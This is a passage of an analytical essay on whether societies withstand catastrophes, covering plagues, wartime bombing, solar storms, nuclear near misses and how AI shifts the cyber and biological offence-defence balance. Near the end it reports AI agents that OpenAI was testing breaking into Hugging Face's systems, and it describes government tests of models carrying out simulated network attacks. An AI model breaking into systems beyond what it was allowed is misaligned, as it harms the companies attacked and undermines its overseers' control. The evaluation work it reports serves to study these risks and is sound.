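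But reports help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the first major crash of an American airline in almost sixteen years. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions on which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

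## Evidence that societies withstand large shocks, and what past survival can prove

Plagues have killed a third of a population and bombers have flattened whole cities, and the survivors have usually rebuilt, sometimes within a few years. A large enough shock to a fragile society should do disproportionate damage, so these recoveries are the best evidence that societies have a general ability to repair themselves and do not depend on a few favourable conditions.

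### Plague, bombing and COVID-19

According to the video channel A Happier World's summary of a chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and about a tenth of the world's population. That global toll is below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but most of its states survived. English kings went on collecting taxes and fighting France. Economic historians estimate that England lost nearly half its people within three years, and that output per person rose by about a third over the next half-century because the survivors had more land and could demand higher wages. Total output stayed below its old level for generations.

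Egypt recovered much less well from the Black Death than England did. Stuart Borsch's *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) attributes the difference partly to irrigation. Egyptian farming depended on canals and dykes that large numbers of labourers had to maintain every year, and when too few labourers were left, the system decayed and harvests shrank. English farmers could abandon their worst fields and keep working the rest. Modern power grids and water systems are more like the canals, because half the staff could not keep them going by running half of each system.

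In the Second World War, Allied bombing killed between 350,000 and 600,000 people in Germany and more than 300,000 in Japan. A firestorm killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943, and most of the city's residents fled, but American investigators later estimated that Hamburg had regained 80 per cent of its productivity within five months. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed nine tenths of its buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps were working, and within a decade the population had returned to its previous size. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most of the bombed Japanese cities had returned to their old rank by size within about 15 years.

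National output took longer to recover than Hamburg's factories did. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's output halved in 1945 and passed its wartime peak in 1953. Germany's fell by about two thirds between 1944 and 1946 and took roughly a decade to recover. Germany's fall was deep enough to meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but it was not worldwide and did not last long enough, since output was back above half its 1944 level by about 1949.

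COVID-19 was a much smaller shock, but it reached almost every country. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people, about 0.2 per cent of humanity, died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the pandemic. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level the following year. The United Nations estimates that life expectancy worldwide fell by more than a year and a half and had recovered by 2023. Food supplies, electricity and communications kept working nearly everywhere.

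A list of famous recoveries leaves out the places that did not recover. Rome, once home to a million people, declined sharply in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s. Recovery is common enough to count against the idea that large shocks usually destroy societies, but it is not guaranteed.

### Substitutes for what a shock destroys

People recover partly by finding other ways to do what they did before. In 1943 American bombers attacked the German town of Schweinfurt, which made a large share of the country's ball bearings. Planners on both sides thought tanks and aircraft could not be built without them. German engineers redesigned machines to use fewer or simpler bearings, drew on stocks and bought more from Sweden. The American government's survey of the bombing found no measurable effect on essential war production.

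The attacks on fuel in 1944 had a very different result. Bombers hit the plants that made petrol from coal, returned whenever repair crews restarted them, and cut German output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Nobody found a substitute, and much of the air force stayed on the ground. Improvisation therefore depended on engineers having alternatives and time to try them, and an opponent defeated it by finding an input with no alternative and attacking it repeatedly.

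After a week of part-time research on possible catastrophes, the blogger Croissanthology concluded in *Is the world actually that vulnerable?* (2026) that civilisation is perhaps 30 per cent ready for most of them and could improvise another 50 per cent in an emergency. Croissanthology still considers AI by far the greatest risk. The percentages are impressions, but the essay's two main examples, solar storms and pandemics, depend on technical claims that are easier to check.

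In a severe solar storm, a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun hits Earth and disturbs its magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long power lines into transformers. The strongest storm on record is the Carrington event of 1859. Croissanthology writes that a repeat would probably destroy most of the world's major transformers and cause blackouts lasting months or years, but that two satellites would give grid operators 20 minutes' warning, enough to shut their grids down safely.

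The warning time is about right for an ordinary storm but optimistic for the worst. The satellites are about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun. The cloud of 1859 took about 17.6 hours to travel the 150 million kilometres from the Sun, an average of nearly 2,400 kilometres a second. At that speed it would have covered the last 1.5 million in about 11 minutes. Telescopes would show the eruption many hours earlier, giving operators time to prepare. But until the last few minutes they couldn't tell which way the cloud's magnetic field points, which largely determines how severe the storm will be.

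The claim about transformers is more pessimistic than much of the evidence. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Québec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power, but engineers restored most of it in nine hours. In 2012 the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids concluded that a severe storm would most likely cause a similar voltage collapse, which leaves most equipment intact. In 2008 the US National Academies publicised a consultant's far worse estimate, that more than 300 large American transformers were at risk and recovery would take four to ten years. Experts still disagree, but if the standards body is right, the world is safer than even Croissanthology supposes.

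New Zealand, the essay's model of good preparation, plans to disconnect selected lines so that less of a storm's current reaches the most vulnerable transformers. Customers would keep their power, so this is not a controlled blackout. Researchers who designed the plan with the grid company calculated that in an extreme storm it would reduce the total unwanted current by 16 per cent and give some protection to 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk. The company disconnected lines during a storm in May 2024 and reported no damage, but that storm was much weaker than the one in 1859. Québec did strengthen its grid after 1989, as the essay suggests, by adding equipment that blocks such currents on its long lines.

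If many transformers did fail, the essay predicts that manufacturers would replace them unusually fast, as American factories did with weapons in the Second World War. But buyers of large transformers now often wait two years or more, and the wartime factories had electricity. Rapid replacement would depend on factories in places where the grid had survived. There could plausibly be such places, because solar storms are usually worst at high latitudes.

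On pandemics, the essay is right that very good masks exist. American standards require the best class of reusable filter to stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles. But air leaks in around the edges of the mask, and the American workplace regulator assumes that a half-face mask with such a filter cuts exposure only tenfold, and a full-face mask fiftyfold. The essay also recommends far-UV lamps, which kill airborne microbes with ultraviolet light that hardly penetrates skin. Researchers reported in 2022 that such lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent in a room-sized chamber, but very few buildings have them. The essay also claims that pandemics tend to weaken over time, which is unreliable, since smallpox kept killing about 30 per cent of the people who caught its main form until vaccination eradicated it.

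The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent case of a substitute built under pressure. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as quickly, but about 4.5 million people had died by the end of the year. The laboratories, factories and delivery companies that supplied the vaccines had kept working during those eleven months, so the vaccines are evidence only of what people can improvise while society is functioning.

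### Surviving, recovering and recovering well

"Resilience" can mean that some people survive, that they rebuild an advanced society, or that they rebuild one worth living in. The evidence for survival is much stronger than the evidence for either kind of rebuilding.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems fail for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes, based on a world of eight billion people:

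| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She doubts that the first case would cause collapse everywhere, though some people she consulted disagreed. One told her that some specialists expect the economy to fail once 40 per cent of people have died or stopped working.

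If collapse did follow, survivors would have what she calls a grace period, in which they could live on food from shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. She roughly estimates that those supplies would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, so she expects violent competition until the population has fallen far enough for the remaining food to last between one and ten years. In the first case, this might leave between 10 and 100 million people. She is therefore optimistic that humanity would avoid extinction even if more than 95 per cent of those who survived the original disaster then died.

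The estimate of food supplies assumes that people eat the food before it spoils, and leaves out livestock and perhaps animal feed. Rodriguez calls the estimate very rough and its sources particularly poor. Her argument depends less on it because between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the survivors still had the land and tools they needed, more than 50 million could feed themselves.

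It is harder to know whether everybody else could learn in time. More than a hundred members of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in a region where the Inuit had hunted for centuries, because they didn't know how to live there. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found most of the knowledge such explorers had lacked. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, plastic bottles and libraries. But someone who has read how to hunt a seal may still be unable to do it while hungry, and Rodriguez says her biggest uncertainty is how hard it would be to survive with only basic knowledge.

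Nuclear winter would make farming impossible in much of the Northern Hemisphere, where the models she cites predict cooling of 10 to 30 degrees Celsius. They predict 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern Hemisphere, so she expects some farming to continue in places such as New Zealand and Australia. Radiation would kill many more people but would not reach everyone. An older study estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Scaling this down to the roughly 2,500 megatons in today's American and Russian arsenals gives 7.5 per cent.

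The most important part of her argument is that scattered groups would face different dangers. Eight million survivors might form 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45 per cent, but she finds it implausible that groups that large would be so likely to die out. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

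Rodriguez warns that even a slight correlation between the groups' fates would make extinction much more likely. If there is a 1 per cent chance of something that kills every group at once, the chance of extinction in the example rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100, and adding more groups barely lowers it. An enemy that searched for survivors could do this, though a drought or a poisoned well hardly could. Manheim worries about a weaker form of this threat, because he expects desperate people to hunt down self-sufficient groups. Rodriguez expects the fighting to stop once there is enough food for those still alive, because attacking others would then be more dangerous than sharing.

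Surviving for a generation would not guarantee recovery. In an unfinished draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez estimated how long it would take to rebuild modern technology if people had returned to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to begin again because it began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song China came close to one, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

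Her best guess is that industry would take 10,000 years to follow farming if history started again, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000. She supposes that leftover tools, books and seeds would make recovery between 3 and 90 times faster. This gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for recovery and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. Assuming a yearly chance of natural extinction of 1 in 870,000, she estimates a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance that people would recover before something else wiped them out.

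That range looks more precise than it is. It allows for asteroids and volcanoes but not for wars, lasting stagnation or permanent damage to the planet. When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She had also become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for a very long time. Fuel is another difficulty. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people have already used up the easily accessible oil, so survivors would have to industrialise by a different path from the one that began in the 1700s. A Happier World expects that 80 million survivors would industrialise again, but says this would be incredibly hard without accessible coal.

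Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, considers both survival and recovery in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of essays about past and possible future collapses. In a comment on the post by A Happier World, he summarised his conclusion that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate a recovered world matter more, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

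Some historical evidence supports this worry. Knowledge and buildings can survive a disaster even when courts, elections and habits of trust do not. After the Black Death, serfdom faded in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. During the plague, townspeople across the Rhineland murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they accused of poisoning wells. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) found that Second World War bombing had a temporary effect on city growth in West Germany but a lasting one in East Germany, and thought the different economic systems were the most likely reason.

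### What eighty years without catastrophe can prove

Since 1945 the world has had nuclear weapons and no catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes. If the yearly risk had been *p* throughout, the chance of getting through 80 years would have been (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 3.7 per cent. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any yearly risk up to about 3.7 per cent. At that upper limit, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 31 per cent over the next ten years and about 95 per cent over the next 80.

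The same calculation for other periods gives:

| Years without the event | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Someone who began by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would, after 80 years without a catastrophe, expect a risk of 1 in 82, or 1.2 per cent. Someone with good reasons to think that catastrophe requires an unlikely series of failures would expect a much lower risk. The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, because at that risk 80 quiet years would happen only about once in 5,000 tries. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century, but the record hardly helps to distinguish it from no risk at all, because a world with that risk would get through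 80 years 92 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which contradicts the fragility argument. If a technology changes the conditions of stability, only the years since the change count. The public has been able to use capable AI chatbots since late 2022. On this test alone, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53 per cent. Confidence in a lower figure has to come from understanding what the systems can do and what would stop them.

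*Homo sapiens* has survived natural dangers for much longer, about 200,000 years, so the last row of the table puts a very low upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. But some researchers doubt that this row is evidence of anything.

### The anthropic shadow

Every observer will find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its history was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that scientists who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody would be left to observe.

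Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already worked through a simple case. Over some long period, let *P* be the chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. For someone alive afterwards, the chance that there was an eruption is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

He uses *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, with people surviving on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 per cent, so people who relied on the average record of inhabited planets would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have had one, whatever the value of *P*.

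Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by using evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before the process had much time to act. Earth formed rather late, so they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than about once in a billion years. This limit covers only dangers from outside, because the age of planets is not evidence about what their inhabitants might invent.

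The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that our having survived makes our record of past disasters misleading. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived whatever happened to Earth. Both know that Earth has had few eruptions and no fatal ones. Jill can treat this as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack should draw the same conclusion because he has the same evidence, even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

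Comparing two hypotheses shows that survival has two opposite effects on the estimate. The chance of an eruption in each of eleven periods is 1 in 2 under one hypothesis and 1 in 11 under the other. Under both, people survive a tenth of eruptions, as before. They have survived all eleven periods and find traces of one eruption.

1. Survival itself favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1, because people would rarely get through eleven periods if eruptions were common.
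2. Among survivors, one eruption in eleven periods favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, because survivors in the safer world would usually have had no eruption at all.
3. Together the evidence favours the lower risk by about 70 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions had been harmless.

Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow focus on the second effect and forget the first. The comparison of 1,000 planets correctly describes what survivors usually find, but it assumes the true risk is known, while people on a real planet have to infer the risk from what they find.

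Thomas's opponents compare humanity to someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches no small fish, which is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that the size of the holes doesn't depend on how many small fish there are, whereas a long history of survival does depend on how often fatal eruptions happen. They disagree about whether to count the existence of observers as evidence or to take it for granted before considering any evidence. If one takes it for granted, the first effect disappears and the anthropic shadow returns. Thomas's position is stronger, since people discovered humanity's long past through geology and biology, and there is no good reason to ignore that discovery. But he has to set aside a difficult question, which philosophers still dispute, about how to reason if one had no idea which person one was. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post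 on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion but admits that it may have missed something, because so many clever people accept the shadow.

This dispute matters little for most of the dangers in the fragility argument. If people survive 90 per cent of catastrophes of some kind instead of 10 per cent, 950 of the 1,000 planets keep their people, and 47 per cent of those have had one. That is close to the true chance of 50 per cent, so the bias is small. Rodriguez thinks that even a severe nuclear war would very probably leave survivors. If so, the fact that none has happened is evidence of how likely one is. The ceiling of 3.7 per cent stands, and its only weakness is that it is so high.

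### Nuclear near misses

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, and the record also shows how safeguards caught some false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they treated the warning as a false alarm. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, which the same checks exposed. The safeguards worked in these cases because the faults affected the displays but not the sensors. The air force also learned from the errors and built a separate facility for tests.

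Other cases depended more on individuals. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right, and the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds rather than rocket flames, but he later said he had thought the alarm about as likely to be real as false. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported a real attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

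During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. The rule that several officers had to agree was a safeguard, but it was luck that Arkhipov was on that submarine rather than one of the others.

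An accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 is evidence both that safeguards can prevent a disaster and that they can come close to failing. A bomber broke up in the air and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. The designers had meant several devices to prevent an accidental explosion, but the others had failed.

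Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents of near nuclear use in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). They found that individual judgement, often against orders or established procedure, had repeatedly prevented disaster. Surviving all 13 does not show that the risk in each was low. If each incident had a 21 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of escaping all 13. The chance of escaping them all would rise to about 50 per cent if the risk in each were 5 per cent.

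Near misses should therefore make people less confident than the calm alone would, because a history with no close calls would fit the 3.7 per cent ceiling equally well and be much more reassuring. They also show why the actual risk is probably below that ceiling, since to start a war, most false alarms had to get past independent sensors, several layers of command and people who did not want one. Governments still keep many such incidents secret, so the thirteen are only those researchers could document.

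### When nobody is left outside to help

The main reply to the optimists is that past shocks were mostly local, brief or unintelligent, and that people outside them could help. Germany and Japan rebuilt after the bombing stopped, with food, money and trade from the United States. Sociologists have found that after ordinary disasters, people cooperate far more often than they loot. Rodriguez observes that even the worst-hit victims of those disasters could expect help, and she does not expect survivors to cooperate in the same way if they know that nobody is coming.

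The conquest of Mexico is closer to the case the pessimists fear. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the ruler. Hernán Cortés and his indigenous allies besieged the weakened city and took it the next year. Epidemics, war and forced labour continued, and by most estimates the indigenous population of central Mexico fell by 80 or 90 per cent within a century. The Aztecs' descendants survived, but the Aztec state never returned. The Black Death killed up to half of the people in European states, but those states survived, in part because no organised enemy from outside the plague's reach arrived to exploit it.

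COVID-19 is a partial counterexample to this reply. The pandemic was global and lasted for years, and for months there was little outside help. Dozens of countries restricted exports of masks and other medical goods in 2020. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, while many people in rich countries were getting their third. Yet no state collapsed because of the pandemic. This is evidence that modern economies, despite depending on one another, can get through a shock that reaches everyone at once.

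The COVID-19 pandemic is weaker evidence about how societies would cope with a deadlier disease. Most people of working age ran a small personal risk from COVID-19, so lorry drivers, farm workers and power station engineers kept going to work. If a disease killed a third of the people who caught it, many of these workers would have good reason to stay at home, and their absence could do more damage than the deaths themselves. Masks and protected living quarters for a few million essential workers would help a great deal, but governments would need to prepare them before the disease appeared.

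The COVID-19 pandemic provides no evidence about how societies would fare against an intelligent opponent. The virus evolved, and some variants partly escaped people's immunity, but only through random mutation and selection. It could not find out what scientists were planning or choose where to strike. An opponent who wanted to prolong the pandemic would have attacked the vaccine factories, as Allied bombers attacked German fuel plants, and gone back each time workers repaired them.

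## How AI changes attack, defence and the time to adapt

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, so the fragility argument works only if AI increases attackers' ability to cause serious harm faster than it increases defenders' ability to prevent it. Researchers discuss this as the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to do harm with a technology relative to those needed to prevent that harm. Evidence that AI helps attackers is therefore not enough to show that it makes society less stable.

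There is no single offence-defence balance for all of AI. Even within cybersecurity, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including how strong the incentive to attack is, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. For example, AI might make attacks on small businesses cheap and common while making it harder to bring down a bank.

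### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. They argue that in many cases the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because an invader can go round it. Building the other half is worth much more, because it closes the gap.

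They apply the same idea to software. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers find *A* of them, and defenders, searching independently, find *D*. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, which are a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the total. On average, the number they can use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Security specialists call these flaws zero days. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, attackers have 1.6 zero days on average. If better tools let each side find four, the average rises to 2.4, which helps attackers. But if each side can already find five, and better tools let both find all ten, the average falls from 2.5 to zero. The same improvement in AI can therefore help attackers of a neglected program and defenders of a well-tested one.

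Attacks also take more work as defenders find more flaws. When defenders have found five of ten flaws, attackers must find two to have one zero day on average. They must find five when defenders have found eight, and all ten when defenders have found nine.

How much defenders gain from searching for flaws depends on how many there are. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders' searches hardly reduce what attackers can use, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. The formula gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, attackers can still use 9.9 of theirs on average. Defenders start to win only when they can find a large share of all the flaws, which was unrealistic for most software when people had to do the searching but might become realistic with AI.

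The formula leaves out that attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers introduce as they add code, which may keep defenders from ever finding them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous. They expected defenders to win in the long run if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

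Extra investment ends up helping defenders when a fully protected point is safe and they can afford to protect every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors get in one another's way and cannot form an unbroken wall around a ship. Suppose each incoming missile meets one interceptor with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. About 5 of 10 missiles would get through, or about 50 of 100, so the damage keeps growing as both sides buy more.

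### Organisations that install fixes slowly

In the software model, a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as defenders find it. That is roughly true of a web browser, because its maker can send a fix to most users within days. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's argument that public knowledge of software helps defenders more than hackers, partly because it prompts programmers to fix flaws. But somebody still has to install the fix. A hospital may own scanners that run only on an old version of Windows, and a water company can't restart its control computers whenever an update arrives.

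In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Almost two months later, a program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world, locking people's files for ransom. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other health services in England and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that the affected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures.

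Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula is easy to extend to such organisations. Suppose again that a program has ten flaws and both sides find equal numbers of them, but that an organisation installs only half of the fixes:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if the organisation installs every fix | Flaws attackers can use if it installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
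| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

Better tools for attackers and defenders never make an organisation safer if it installs half the fixes or fewer. It becomes steadily easier to attack until no flaws are left to find. AI could therefore make the best-defended companies safer while hospitals and utilities become more exposed, even if everyone's tools improve equally.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call slow organisations "trailing-edge organizations" and think most discussion of AI and cybersecurity overlooks them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

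This neglect may have been fairly rational, because there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. Suppose an attack on a small company takes 5,000 dollars' worth of skilled work and has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in a ransom of 100,000. The average return is 2,000 dollars, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost of the work to 500 dollars, attacking every company like this one becomes profitable, even though their defences are no worse than before. Fear of prison also deters criminals, and Murphy and Stone observe that investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malicious code. Attacks by AI might leave fewer such clues.

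These companies fit the fragility argument well, because they have been safe only while skilled attackers were scarce. But the damage need not last. Murphy and Stone note that companies usually spend much more on security after an attack. Companies can also switch to software that a large provider hosts and updates, although they would then share that provider's failures, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

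### Simulated cyberattacks and AI-assisted defence

The best public measurements of AI's ability to attack computers come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gives them cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The length of task grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster one.

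AISI also runs longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A success rate of 30 per cent may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. In a real company, though, a failed attempt may alert the people who guard the network. AISI's simulated networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The results show that models can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often they would succeed against a company that was watching for attacks.

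AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each task so that it can compare results over time. Models do better without this limit, so the measurements are too low. They are also uncertain, because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people actually take to do them. AI cyberattacks are no longer confined to simulations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

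Defenders have benefited from the same abilities. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a database program. Programmers fixed the flaw before it reached the public. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a competition that ended in August 2025, in which automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43. AISI also says that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

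This is good evidence that AI can help software makers find flaws before attackers do. There is much less evidence that it speeds up installation in places that are slow to install fixes. If installing a fix means taking a scanner out of service for a day, a hospital manager faces the same problem whether a person or an AI system wrote the fix.

### The biology trial

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs laboratory skills as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire those skills. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance in a laboratory on tasks that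 together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had not enabled the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result.

A difference of one person is almost no evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent of people with AI and 19 per cent of those without it would succeed. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

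Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI multiplied the number of people capable of causing devastation by 1.4, a small yearly risk would rise by about the same factor.

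AI helps beginners much more with biology questions answered on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and a practised eye, which may be why both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. People in the trial who used AI more did no better with the task the researchers examined, and their belief that it was helping declined over the eight weeks.

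The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its result may not hold for later models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. The 2025 models often made mistakes in one of the central tasks, and newer ones may make fewer. People are also getting better at using AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes a more worrying result, though it concerns writing a plan, which is much easier than carrying one out. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone.

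In some ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But we can learn little from the trial about people who already have some training. A trained biologist can judge which of a model's suggestions make sense, so AI may help an expert in a hostile group more than it helps a beginner.

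Defenders against a disease don't have to protect everybody. If each infected person would infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once two thirds of people are immune. If each would infect fifteen, 93 per cent must be immune. Enough investment could therefore favour defenders in biology too, but only after they had made a vaccine and given it to billions of people. A better AI model may not always help them even to make the vaccine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction system, which may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker system.

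### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so better defence can make war more likely. AI could help a country find its rival's missile submarines by picking out faint signals in data from many sensors. That would make what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike" more feasible.

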